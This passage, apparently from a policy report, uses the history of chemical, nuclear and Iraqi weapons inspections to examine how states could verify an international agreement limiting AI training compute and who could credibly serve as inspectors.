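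The trials could not settle who should decide when host and inspectors disagreed. Consultations in 1989 had left this open. In 1991 Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States proposed that the final boundary of the site should need the host's approval, and this became the most criticised part of their plan. Governments had to choose how much sovereignty to give up, and more experience of inspecting bunkers would not have helped them decide. Under the final treaty, the two sides still negotiate access to particular places, so the haggling that spoiled the early British exercises could happen again.

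### What a cooperative host cannot show

The trial inspections showed quite well how long an inspection took, how much it disrupted a site and which secrets it put at risk, but not how often inspectors would catch a cheat. Egypt accurately declared that it made sodium toluene sulphonate, so there was no false declaration to detect. Cooper does not describe any exercise in which the hosts planted a violation for the inspectors to find. Including a nuclear scientist on the British team seriously tested whether inspectors would learn secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but there was no equally serious test of whether they would learn enough to detect a violation.

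Most of the inspectors were also from the same country as their hosts. Egypt admitted only its own citizens, to protect the company's secrets. These inspectors spoke the same language as the plant's staff and worked for the same government, so they had little reason to suspect deception.

Some exercises in 1990 came closer to real conditions because they involved governments with opposing interests, though these governments had still consented to the visits. In August, West German military experts inspected a Soviet army storage site in East Germany on 24 hours' notice, under an accord between Bonn and Moscow, and found neither chemical weapons nor signs of recent storage. That month, American and Soviet negotiators reached a preliminary agreement to hold two trial challenge inspections together.

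In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, so nobody had used the well-rehearsed procedure for managed access at a challenged site against a suspected violator.

States preparing an AI agreement could run better trials by planting violations. One team would hide a forbidden job on a cluster, another would look for it, and the operator would answer questions as if it had something to conceal. This would need many repetitions. Even if inspectors found the hidden job in all ten of ten trials, their true success rate could be as low as 74%, because a team with that rate would find all ten about 5% of the time. Ten trials would be a lot for one country, but the chemical negotiators received 17 reports of trial inspections in a single year.

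### Who could host an AI rehearsal

A state can rehearse an AI inspection without having trained its own model, but it needs a real cluster, the people who run it, and permission to interfere with its operation. Egypt's inspectors depended on the plant's staff to take samples and explain losses. AI inspectors would need similar help from engineers who know why a job stopped or where a cable leads.

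A public supercomputer would be the easiest place to start. The government can usually arrange access to the building, and the machine runs jobs for many users, which makes a planted job harder to spot. Running one on 5% of 4,096 chips for three days would use about 15,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of what the Swiss centre gave to Apertus and related models.

A rehearsal could better test whether inspectors can tell innocent irregularities from suspicious ones if it used the long training run of a national model programme. But someone else could supply such a run by training a research model on the public machine or by lending the checkpoints and logs from an earlier project.

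Both kinds of site have the same weakness as the French ammunition depot. A supercomputer used for open research and an open model project like Apertus have relatively few secrets, so inspecting them would do little to test rules for managed access. Britain learned most about managed access by inspecting sites where it had a lot to protect. A commercial data centre would be a far better test, because its owner would worry about customers' data, unreleased models and the methods that make its chips efficient. The data centre could also be much larger.

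Governments would need to persuade companies to take part, although Merck Frosst's role in the Canadian trial shows that a firm with valuable secrets may agree. A government could begin on a public machine, where mistakes would do less harm, and then take the improved procedure to a commercial site. It should probably include at least two sites in one exercise. Egypt's worry about companies shifting production between plants applies even more to computing, because an operator can move a job to another data centre without transporting anything.

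A country without a suitable cluster could still test part of an agreement. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992), Austria submitted the results of a trial in August 1992 that tested a definition by trying to identify which of its own facilities would count as "capable" under the treaty. A government could do the same with a draft rule on AI clusters by listing every domestic data centre the rule would cover and finding out which owners could supply the information it requires. That would take power engineers, people who know the chip market and a few months of telephone calls.

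## States that designed verification without owning the weapons

Finland had no chemical weapons and Norway had no nuclear weapons, yet both helped design ways to verify agreements about them. Finnish chemists worked out how laboratories should identify banned chemicals. Swedish and Norwegian seismologists helped plan the network that now monitors for nuclear tests, and Norwegian scientists later worked with Britain on how to verify that a warhead has been dismantled. These cases count heavily against the idea that a state has to build a weapon to verify agreements about it. In each case, though, the state without the weapons borrowed something from a state that had them or had once had them.

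### Finland's chemists

The Finnish project began in 1973 under Jorma Miettinen, a chemist known for his research on nuclear fallout. He had measured radioactivity in snow in 1955, and later in lichen, reindeer and people in Lapland who ate reindeer meat. According to an obituary from Academia Scientiarum Fennica (2017), he ran the chemical weapons project for 15 years with money from the Foreign Ministry. In the early 1980s he asked Marjatta Rautio, a pharmacist with a doctorate on barbiturates, to manage it. Miettinen was used to finding traces of a substance in messy natural samples, and detecting nerve agent in soil is a similar problem.

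The University of Helsinki's *Marjatta Rautio* describes the project as the first research of its kind outside the military. The team could therefore publish everything. By 1994 it had produced 22 reports, which VERIFIN's *Blue Book* calls the original Blue Books. The team presented them to the Conference on Disarmament while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty.

Mass spectrometry is one of the main methods in this kind of work. An instrument breaks the molecules in a sample into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Each chemical gives a characteristic pattern, which the chemist compares with the pattern from a pure sample. The pattern also depends on the instrument and its settings, so Rautio told delegates in September 1988 that laboratories had to record reference data and test real samples under identical conditions, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record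 of the Four Hundred and Eighty-First Plenary Meeting* (1988).

Finland's prototype database still held little data on the listed chemicals at that point, because the team was producing fresh data under its new standard procedures. Britain, which had given up its chemical weapons in the 1950s, made this work easier by donating some chemicals, and Switzerland offered more. The team did not need to be taught how to make a chemical shell to do this work.

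Rautio also suggested sending samples to laboratories under code numbers. The chemists would not know which site a sample came from, so they could not favour a country or learn a company's secrets. The organisers would include control samples whose contents they knew, so that they could spot a laboratory that made mistakes.

In 1989 Rautio began testing the methods with laboratories in eight other countries. Academia Scientiarum Fennica's *Marjatta Rautio* (2014) reports four of these "round-robin" tests, each with 10 to 17 laboratories. One used samples that imitated those from a military site, and 15 countries took part in it, according to Hynninen's *Letter Dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland* (1992). Another used water and soil. The results went into a manual of recommended procedures.

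The OPCW now tests its laboratories' competence in a similar way. Its database of chemical signatures grew out of work that Rautio began with a Swiss laboratory in 1988. The OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents* adds that the Finnish procedures were meant to be the basis for accrediting laboratories. Finland also went from designing the checks to helping carry them out. The project became a permanent institute, VERIFIN, in 1994, and in 1998 the OPCW named it one of the first laboratories allowed to analyse its samples. *Finland and Arms Control* (Tuomioja, 2013) reports that the institute had trained more than 900 chemists by 2013.

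Some experience could only be gained where the weapons were. In 1992 Rautio, a Finnish pharmacist, worked at Al Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons factory, as a member of the UN commission dismantling the country's arsenal. Part of her job was to teach Iraqi chemists how to measure sarin, which the plant had made.

AI verification could use round-robin tests too. The Apertus team saved a checkpoint about every 24 minutes on 4,096 chips, so replaying the stretch between two checkpoints would take about 1,640 chip-hours. A laboratory with 64 similar chips could do it in a little over a day if it worked as efficiently. Ten laboratories replaying ten stretches each would use about 160,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of what the Swiss centre gave to Apertus and related models. If the organiser secretly altered some of the records beforehand, it could see which laboratories noticed and which raised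 false alarms. The staff would have to be good at getting someone else's training code to run, but they wouldn't need a model of their own.

### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send waves through the ground, and seismologists had been studying those waves long before anyone negotiated a test ban. Norway's rock carries signals from the former Soviet test sites well, and in 1968 the United States agreed to pay to build and run a large array of seismometers there. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* describes 22 groups of instruments spread over an area 110 kilometres across. A Norwegian defence institute built the array, and a small group of scientists at a new civilian centre, NORSAR, learned to use it.

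An array can pick up signals that a single instrument would miss. The analyst shifts each recording in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up, then adds the recordings together. The signal grows with the number of instruments, while random noise grows only with its square root:

improvement in signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √N

With the array's 132 short-period instruments, the improvement would be about elevenfold in the ideal case, where the signal is the same at every instrument and the noise at each is independent of the noise at the others.

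In 1976 the American agency that paid for the array decided to shrink it. The NORSAR staff and American colleagues then tried something much smaller, starting with six instruments about two kilometres across. They got the direction of an event from the way the wave crossed the array, and its distance from the gap between a fast wave (P) and a slow one (Lg):

distance ≈ gap ÷ (1/speed of Lg − 1/speed of P)

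At typical speeds of 3.5 and 8 kilometres a second, a gap of one minute means that the event was about 370 kilometres away. The small array's locations differed from those of the whole Nordic network by a median of 30 kilometres, a good result given that the network's own locations were uncertain by 10 to 30 kilometres or more. A full version with 25 instruments opened in 1985, and other countries copied it. Norway had helped invent a new monitoring tool, though with American money and instruments and help from two American weapons laboratories.

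Sweden's main contribution was to get experts from many countries to test a shared system. The forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976 at Sweden's suggestion. Both of the group's chairmen were Swedish, and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was its secretary for all 20 years. Today's network is based on the group's 1978 proposal to link more than 50 seismic stations through the communications network of the world's weather services and send their data to international centres.

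Sweden is a less clear-cut case than Norway because its defence research institute had done research on nuclear weapons before the country gave up the idea of building them. Ola Dahlman, chairman from 1983, was a seismologist at the institute's Hagfors Observatory when he wrote *Seismological Array Stations and Global Seismicity* (1972). Seismology did not depend on the weapons research, but Swedish experts may have started with a better idea of what they were trying to detect.

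The group ran its first large trial in 1984. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, by Romney, Huszar and colleagues, reports that 37 countries sent data over the weather network.

A harder trial ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries and data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The stations reported about 65,000 signals. Roughly 20% arrived late, and the centres could not match more than half of the signals to any event, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). All four centres reported only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins. The teams were competent, had shared instructions and had no reason to cheat, so replay laboratories should probably expect similar trouble the first time they try to agree on a result.

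The third trial, which began on 1 January 1995, used a single data centre in Arlington, Virginia. After a year, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, reports that in well-covered regions the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. The group wanted to locate any event on land to within an area of 1,000 square kilometres, but doing so still required a lot of calibration. The trial ended on 20 February 2000, when a permanent centre in Vienna took over (North and Stead).

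The UN adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring network is operating. Ringdal and colleagues report that 303 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified by late 2021, and the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

The nuclear powers also supplied the explosions. Seismologists need recordings of known explosions to learn how to tell them from earthquakes, and American and Soviet testing produced hundreds. The Group of Scientific Experts had not yet taken up the problem of telling the two apart by the summer of 1991, although Norway had submitted a paper on it in 1976. Norway could record Soviet tests from its own territory without permission. A training run sends no such signal across a border, so the recordings that a national model programme could supply are more valuable.

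### Verifying a warhead without learning its design

In 2007, Britain and Norway began a harder project, which was to work out how inspectors could verify the dismantling of a nuclear weapon without learning how it works. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other states get nuclear weapons, and it forbids Norway to seek such help. Norway brought in four laboratories with experience in reactor technology, radiation protection, defence research and seismology. Britain brought in its Atomic Weapons Establishment.

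The two countries swapped roles for their first exercises. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin, while the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt-60 and had no weapon design that anyone could leak. The main exercise took place in Norway in June 2009, after a preparatory visit in December 2008. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described it in detail.

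The inspectors had to follow the radioactive part of the bomb from one sealed container to the next. They checked the rooms for hidden radioactive material and put seals on doors and containers. To prevent anyone from swapping a seal, they added glitter glue, photographed its random pattern and later compared that photograph with a new one. The work was slow, and some seals peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

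To check what was inside a container, they used a device called an information barrier. It works in three steps:

1. A germanium detector measures the energies of the gamma rays coming through the container.
2. A simple computer compares them with those expected from the declared material.
3. The device shows a green light for a match or a red light for no match, and deletes the data.

A green light is useful only to someone who trusts the box that produces it. The two countries therefore designed the box together, and each built its own prototype from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for another, then take the removed one apart to look for tampering.

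The device gave a green light all four times the inspectors used it, and they were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout. They could not confirm that the object they started with was an Odin bomb. The two governments call this the initialisation problem. They concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help track an object through dismantling, but that its role in identifying the object was unclear.

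In December 2010 Norway took the inspectors' role at a site belonging to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, and this exercise went less well. The hosts would not show building plans or discuss how the container was made, so the Norwegians could not judge whether their seals would hold or whether someone could fool the detector. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) says that they left with an incomplete picture of the site and were unsure how what they had seen fitted into the dismantling process. More skill at measuring radiation would not have helped much with these problems.

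The partners later adapted the device for plutonium. It would give a green light only if:

plutonium-239 ÷ plutonium-240 ≥ agreed threshold

Suppose that the threshold is 10. Material with 94% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 16 and passes. Plutonium from spent reactor fuel, with perhaps 60% and 24%, has a ratio of 2.5 and fails. The inspectors learn whether the material is suitable for weapons without learning its exact composition. The team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014, but still described it as a research tool. Britain thus supplied a licensed test site as well as a real weapons complex for rehearsals. Britain also benefited, as it found that the Norwegians challenged its long-standing assumptions.

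AI verification has an initialisation problem too. A hash identifies a model far more reliably than any glitter seal identifies a physical object, but it cannot show that the model came from the declared training run, and judging that takes experience with large training runs.

Unlike with nuclear weapons, no treaty stops a state from learning how to train a model, and the Swiss have published their code. A verification team without a national model could therefore study model training firsthand, whereas Norway could never study a warhead that way. The team would, however, have much worse access to the frontier companies' methods.

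### How far neighbouring expertise goes

The Finns, Swedes and Norwegians were all looking for physical signs that don't change. Sarin molecules have the same mass everywhere, and plutonium-239 gives off the same gamma rays now as it did in 1945, so the experts could take their time. Finland's project ran for 20 years before the chemical treaty was ready for signature. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for 20 years before the UN adopted the test ban, and a design from 1978 was still useful at the end.

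Even when the signs to look for were stable, expertise from one field needed some adjustment before it could be used in another. In 1990 three American national laboratories studied what the chemical treaty could learn from nuclear inspections. Mullen, in *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention*, concluded that the nuclear system was not a direct model. Accounting for material, which is central to nuclear inspections, was less useful for chemicals. Sampling methods and the use of a central laboratory supported by national ones transferred more easily.

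An AI verifier can also measure some physical things, such as chips, power and network traffic, but what the measurements mean can change within a few years. A training method that let chips exchange results less often would probably weaken the rhythm in power use that verifiers look for, and new types of chip can change what a correct replay looks like. A 20-year research programme would end with results about the machines that were in use when it began.

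States could reduce this problem by writing technical standards into the agreement. Rautio's laboratories got comparable results partly because they had agreed on how to run their instruments. An AI agreement could likewise set a standard for how operators record their runs, or even require exactly repeatable training. The standard would need regular updates, but inspectors would have less to judge for themselves.

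Three fields seem closest to the ones that the Nordic states drew on:

| Field | What its experts could help design | What could make the design out of date | What they would still need from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power engineering | Meters that recognise training from outside the servers | Training methods with a weaker or different rhythm | Power records from large runs of known type |
| Chip design | Network taps and simple processors that both sides can trust; rules for exact replay | New chips and number formats | Details of how commercial chips do arithmetic |
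| Supercomputer operation | Accounts of chip time; inspection routines; secure replay clusters | New training software and much larger clusters | Logs from frontier runs, including the failures |

Power engineers are probably the nearest counterparts to the seismologists, since both interpret faint signals from a distance. Chip designers resemble the people who built the information barrier, but their job is much harder because a device that monitors AI traffic has to be fast, while a radiation detector can use a very simple computer. Supercomputer operators come closest to judging a training run from the inside. They know how large machines behave, but would need help from people who understand how a model changes during training.

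The historical cases show that the expertise needed for verification does not all have to be in one country. They can't show that verification would work if nobody involved had built the thing being verified, because the United States and the Soviet Union both took part in the Group of Scientific Experts, and British weapons scientists worked with the Norwegians. Norway got into test-ban verification because of its geology and an American offer to pay. A country that hosts large foreign-owned data centres because its electricity is cheap might have a similar opportunity today, if the owners let its engineers attach a meter.

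## Whose inspections other states believe

Most arms control treaties leave inspection to the states that signed them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, gives counts from the same 99 arrangements but puts the number of treaties at 31. Both papers came from a two-day research event in April 2026.

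| Who inspects | Treaties between two states | Treaties among more than two |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| A body that the treaty creates, or an existing outside body | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

One reason for the difference is administrative. If every party inspected every other, ten states would need 90 inspection arrangements and 100 would need 9,900. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. The percentages are consistent with both explanations and can't be used to choose between them.

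Chennery and colleagues find some support for the second explanation in challenge inspections. International bodies run only 21 of the 99 arrangements but 9 of the 13 that involve a challenge. However, a right to challenge is not evidence that anyone would believe the inspection's result, and for 25 years no state used its right to challenge under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The database records whom each treaty appoints as inspectors, but not whether other governments believed them or whether they came from states that owned the weapons. The 99 arrangements are also not independent cases, since each treaty contributes about three. And the data leave out agreements that states never reached because they could not settle who would inspect.

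If Washington and Beijing signed a bilateral agreement, the precedents suggest that each would send its own inspectors. Each government would then mainly have to trust its own engineers, and it wouldn't matter much whether Switzerland or South Korea had trained a model. But the two might depart from precedent. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible technical secretariat, run by both governments, that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. An agreement among many states would need something similar, and its members would have to decide whose nationals they could accept.

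### A verifier with no laboratory to favour

The Lowy Institute argued on 28 September 2026 that Australia would make a good verifier because it has no frontier AI models. A country with frontier laboratories might inspect them leniently, or use an inspection to learn a rival's methods. Australia has no frontier laboratory to protect or to improve with stolen secrets, and its efforts to build domestic models are far behind.

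By this reasoning, a national model programme makes a state less credible, but the size of the effect should depend on the programme's goal. South Korea's teams are trying to come close to the leading models, so they could clearly use anything they saw in an American data centre. The Swiss team does not have that goal, though an American company might still hesitate to show its methods to people who publish nearly everything they do.

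The institute's precedent is the nuclear test ban. The 1996 negotiations required consensus, so a single state could block the text. Australia took the draft directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia also hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

This is good evidence that a state without nuclear weapons can rescue a treaty, but weaker evidence that other states would believe its reports of cheating. A government that doubts an Australian seismic reading can compare it with readings from other countries. If only one team inspects a data centre, as may happen, there are no other inspectors' findings to compare.

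The institute admits that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally, because Australia is a US ally. It therefore proposes Australia as a contributor to a multilateral body, not as the sole referee. Australia has no frontier laboratory, which removes one conflict of interest, but several others remain. Its government has an agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations, and the country hosts 160 data centres, with 90 more in development.

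### What a model-building state could offer

The opposite argument is that experience training models makes a state's findings more convincing. Its engineers could recognize a false technical excuse. If an ally reported a violation, the government could examine the evidence itself instead of relying on the ally's word. It could also offer its own clusters for inspection, which would make other states more willing to accept its demands for access to theirs.

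Reciprocal access has a strong precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side tolerated the intrusion partly because it had the same right in return.

For such an exchange, though, a state needs a site that the other side wants to see. Australia could offer some of its data centres without training any model, while a government that trained its national model on a rented foreign cloud might have no site to offer. Access to the cluster that trained Apertus would also be a modest offer in exchange for access to an American cluster of 100,000 chips.

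The other two advantages depend on whether expertise helps inspectors detect lies, and whether governments accept findings they are able to check. The UN inspections of Iraq provide evidence on both questions.

### How inspectors saw through Iraq's cover stories

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) took charge of everything except the nuclear programme, which it left mainly to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, describes how governments lent the two bodies hundreds of experts, many from defence laboratories, for two weeks or more at a time. Six of the ten main contributors Tucker names, including Australia, Sweden and Switzerland,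 had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons of their own.

Iraq had prepared technical excuses for its uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya. It said the plant tested high-voltage transformers. When inspectors found calutrons, which are large electromagnets that separate uranium atoms by mass, Iraq called them mass spectrometers. The second excuse had some basis in physics, because a mass spectrometer also sorts particles by mass, though on a far smaller scale.

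A state with nuclear weapons could still fail to recognise the equipment. Expertise that a country once had is of little use if the people looking at the images don't have it. American analysts had seen the huge saucer-shaped objects in images but could not identify them, even though the United States had enriched uranium with calutrons during the Second World War. An informant helped the inspectors identify the objects.

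At Al Hakam, Iraq claimed to be making a bacterial pesticide. The inspectors noticed that the factory's spray drier could produce particles too fine for that purpose. For small particles in still air:

falling speed ≈ density × gravity × diameter² ÷ (18 × viscosity of air)

A particle as dense as water and 50 micrometres across takes about 40 seconds to fall three metres. One 5 micrometres across takes over an hour, so it would drift away from the crops, and people could breathe it deep into their lungs. Documents later confirmed that Al Hakam was a biological weapons plant, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996. A pesticide engineer could have noticed the mismatch, but a weapons specialist would have recognised more quickly that such fine particles suited a weapon.

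The inspectors needed no weapons knowledge to notice another clue. Iraq declared that only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme. The inspectors saw that the list had leaders and technicians but no middle managers, and they eventually found that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. An AI inspector could look for similar gaps in a list of the people who supposedly ran a cluster.

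Some of the necessary knowledge was still scarce. Very few states had people with hands-on experience of producing chemical and biological agents in bulk and putting them into weapons, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM in 1999. This supports the case for model-building states. However, inspectors in Iraq were hunting for weapons, while inspectors enforcing a compute cap would mostly be looking at legal work.

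### How intelligence links damaged UNSCOM

UNSCOM gained skill by depending on a few governments, but that dependence also drew suspicion. Governments paid nearly all of its staff. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and before each flight UNSCOM told Washington which places it wanted photographed. Inspectors had instructions not to take orders from their own governments, but Tucker thought national interests influenced many of them, if only unconsciously.

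In March 1999, CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* cited a Washington Post report that American agents posing as UN inspectors had spied on the Iraqi military for three years. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence, and its spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Post reported that American agencies had secretly rigged UNSCOM equipment to eavesdrop on military communications. They had installed the equipment in 1996 in connection with the cameras that monitored Iraqi sites. According to TIME, inspectors who faced constant concealment gradually turned from monitoring to spying.

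Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, writes that allegations of this kind led to UNSCOM's departure from Iraq. That is doubtful for the best-known newspaper reports, which appeared in January and March 1999, after the inspectors had left in December 1998. However, Iraq had complained of American influence for years and had temporarily banned American inspectors. The reports probably did more to prevent UNSCOM's return than to cause its departure.

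This history supports the Lowy Institute's worry about spying, but having a head from a neutral country was not enough to prevent it. UNSCOM's first head, Rolf Ekéus, was a respected Swedish ambassador who had chaired the chemical weapons negotiations, but the organisation's staff, planes and equipment came from other governments.

### Accurate findings that governments set aside

UNMOVIC tried to correct UNSCOM's weaknesses.

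| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid them | The UN employed nearly all of them |
| Training | Mostly on the job | Several weeks before deployment |
| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly its own |
| Satellite images | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with extra images from governments |

UNMOVIC also accepted intelligence from governments without giving any in return. It probably received less information as a result, because agencies like to hear whether their tips were useful, but the commission judged that the rule strengthened its independence.

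Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) concluded that the UN's assessments just before the war were remarkably close to what investigators later found. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former IAEA inspector recalls that by early 2003 the agency was highly confident that Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort, and regularly told the Security Council so. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

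The American government had more weapons expertise than almost any other and could examine the inspectors' evidence for itself, yet it did not accept their conclusion. It may have disbelieved the inspectors, or it may have had other reasons for going to war. Either way, the episode counts against the idea that a state will accept sound findings once it has the skill to check them.

The host's behaviour mattered as well. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons and the records of them, so it could not prove they were gone even when it was telling the truth. UNMOVIC contrasts this with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in. Inspections there went smoothly, and others accepted both countries' declarations. An AI developer that deleted its training logs could likewise be unable to prove it had followed the rules, even if it had.

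Iraq is an extreme case because it was a defeated state that had to accept inspectors with the right to go anywhere, and it had no right to inspect anyone else. UNMOVIC warns that many of its lessons may not carry over to other inspections. Its lessons about staffing seem likely to carry over, though, since any inspectorate has to get its people and equipment from somewhere.

### Four ways to make inspectors more believable

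**Mixed teams.** A team from many countries makes it harder for the host state to accuse all the inspectors of serving the same government. UNMOVIC built a roster of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries and found that this breadth helped in its dealings with Iraq. People from countries without the relevant weapons also brought different viewpoints, which sometimes tempered the specialists' judgments. But a team chosen mainly for its range of nationalities may lack someone who understands the equipment.

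The OPCW sends each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention a list of proposed inspectors, and a state can reject any of them in writing. Once it has received notice of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from the team. States can therefore keep out suspected spies without delaying a particular inspection, but they could also keep out the most capable inspectors.

That risk would be serious for AI because experience of very large training runs is concentrated in the United States and China. Suppose an inspectorate has 12 people with this experience: eight Americans, three Chinese and one Korean. If China refuses the Americans and the United States refuses the Chinese, only the Korean can inspect both countries. A few more national programmes could add Swiss, Emirati and more Korean engineers. For credibility, this is probably the best argument for national models. These engineers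 don't need to know more than their American counterparts, as long as they know enough and both countries will admit them.

A Swiss citizen who had worked for an American developer might serve equally well as an inspector and have more experience with frontier models. China would have to decide whether the inspector's Swiss citizenship mattered more than their past work for an American company.

**Confidentiality duties.** CWC inspectors work under strict rules of conduct, which Moss suggests may be partly a response to the allegations about UNSCOM. Inspectors can be punished under such rules for leaking, but an engineer who has seen a clever way of connecting chips will still remember it. Lawfare compares inspectors with software, which programmers can design to keep only what the check requires. Automated checks would therefore reduce the number of people who see sensitive information.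 Someone would still have to visit the building to make sure that the checks were running on the right machines.

**Shared equipment.** A mixed team offers little protection if one government has hidden a transmitter in the team's camera. UNMOVIC dealt with this mainly by buying its own instruments, which also let inspectors train on them before they went to Iraq. For AI, both the host and the inspectorate would have to trust the network taps and replay computers. The radiation detector that Britain and Norway designed together is one precedent.

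None of these measures removes politics from the organisation that runs the inspections. The Washington Institute criticised UNMOVIC as less independent than UNSCOM because the Security Council had a much larger role in managing it. Freeing inspectors from one powerful government may give several governments more control over them.

### Pay, tenure and the supply of inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with fewer well-paid alternatives, so existing inspectorates have not had to compete with salaries this high.

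A small team would be affordable. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, less than a tenth of the cost of one frontier training run. An international organisation may find it harder to agree on an exception to its salary scale than to find the money. Many useful inspectors would also come from supercomputing centres, where salaries are lower, and some people have already left AI companies for public work at the UK's testing institute.

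The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes a brain drain. With about 100 inspectors, the OPCW must replace at least 14 a year. If every inspector stayed the full term and starting dates were evenly spread, inspectors would have served three and a half years on average.

A limit like this might do less harm in AI, where an engineer who left industry seven years ago could be badly out of date. But inspectors also need to know the sites, the records and the people. At UNSCOM, new arrivals spent much of their time learning what their predecessors had known, which is why UNMOVIC recommended a larger permanent core. An AI inspectorate could keep long-serving staff who have this knowledge and bring in engineers for shorter periods.

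Whether national model programmes would help to supply those engineers depends on the time scale. At first, the programmes would compete for them. A programme trying to finish a large run on schedule needs the same people to diagnose faulty clusters, and it is unlikely to lend out the best of them. UNSCOM had a similar experience, with governments offering many of their top experts in the early years and less experienced people later.

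Over a longer period, the programmes would train people who did not previously have the skill. Suppose a programme employs 50 engineers, a tenth of them leave each year, and one in five of the leavers is willing to become an inspector:

50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 recruit a year

Ten such programmes would produce ten recruits a year. An inspectorate the size of the OPCW's, with the same tenure limit, would need at least 14 new people a year. Perhaps only a third of them would need experience of large training runs, in which case the programmes could meet the demand. But if only one leaver in fifty was willing to become an inspector, because the rest went to companies that paid several times as much, the ten programmes together would produce one recruit a year.

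With a roster like UNMOVIC's, engineers could keep their jobs and serve as inspectors for a few weeks at a time. But this would bring back the conflict of interest that worries the Lowy Institute, because an engineer who inspected a rival's cluster would return to work on a national model soon afterwards. Rosters seem better suited to supercomputing staff and academics, or to checks that reveal little about the operator's methods.

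### Exchanges between experts

Experts can also build trust before there is any inspectorate to join. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) propose an expert verification exchange. Both come from the nuclear weapons field and think its specialists should talk more with people working on AI verification. They want technical work to start now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, but they warn that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

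Exchanges could pass on tacit knowledge without anyone changing jobs. They could also give each government a few of its own people who had seen the other side's methods and could explain why a finding was sound. Staff from national programmes could take part, but for a US–China agreement the exchange would eventually have to include American and Chinese engineers who run frontier clusters.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Scientists from each country visited the other's test site and measured the force of a nuclear explosion there. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions, but they had never agreed on how to verify it. The treaty came into force in 1990.
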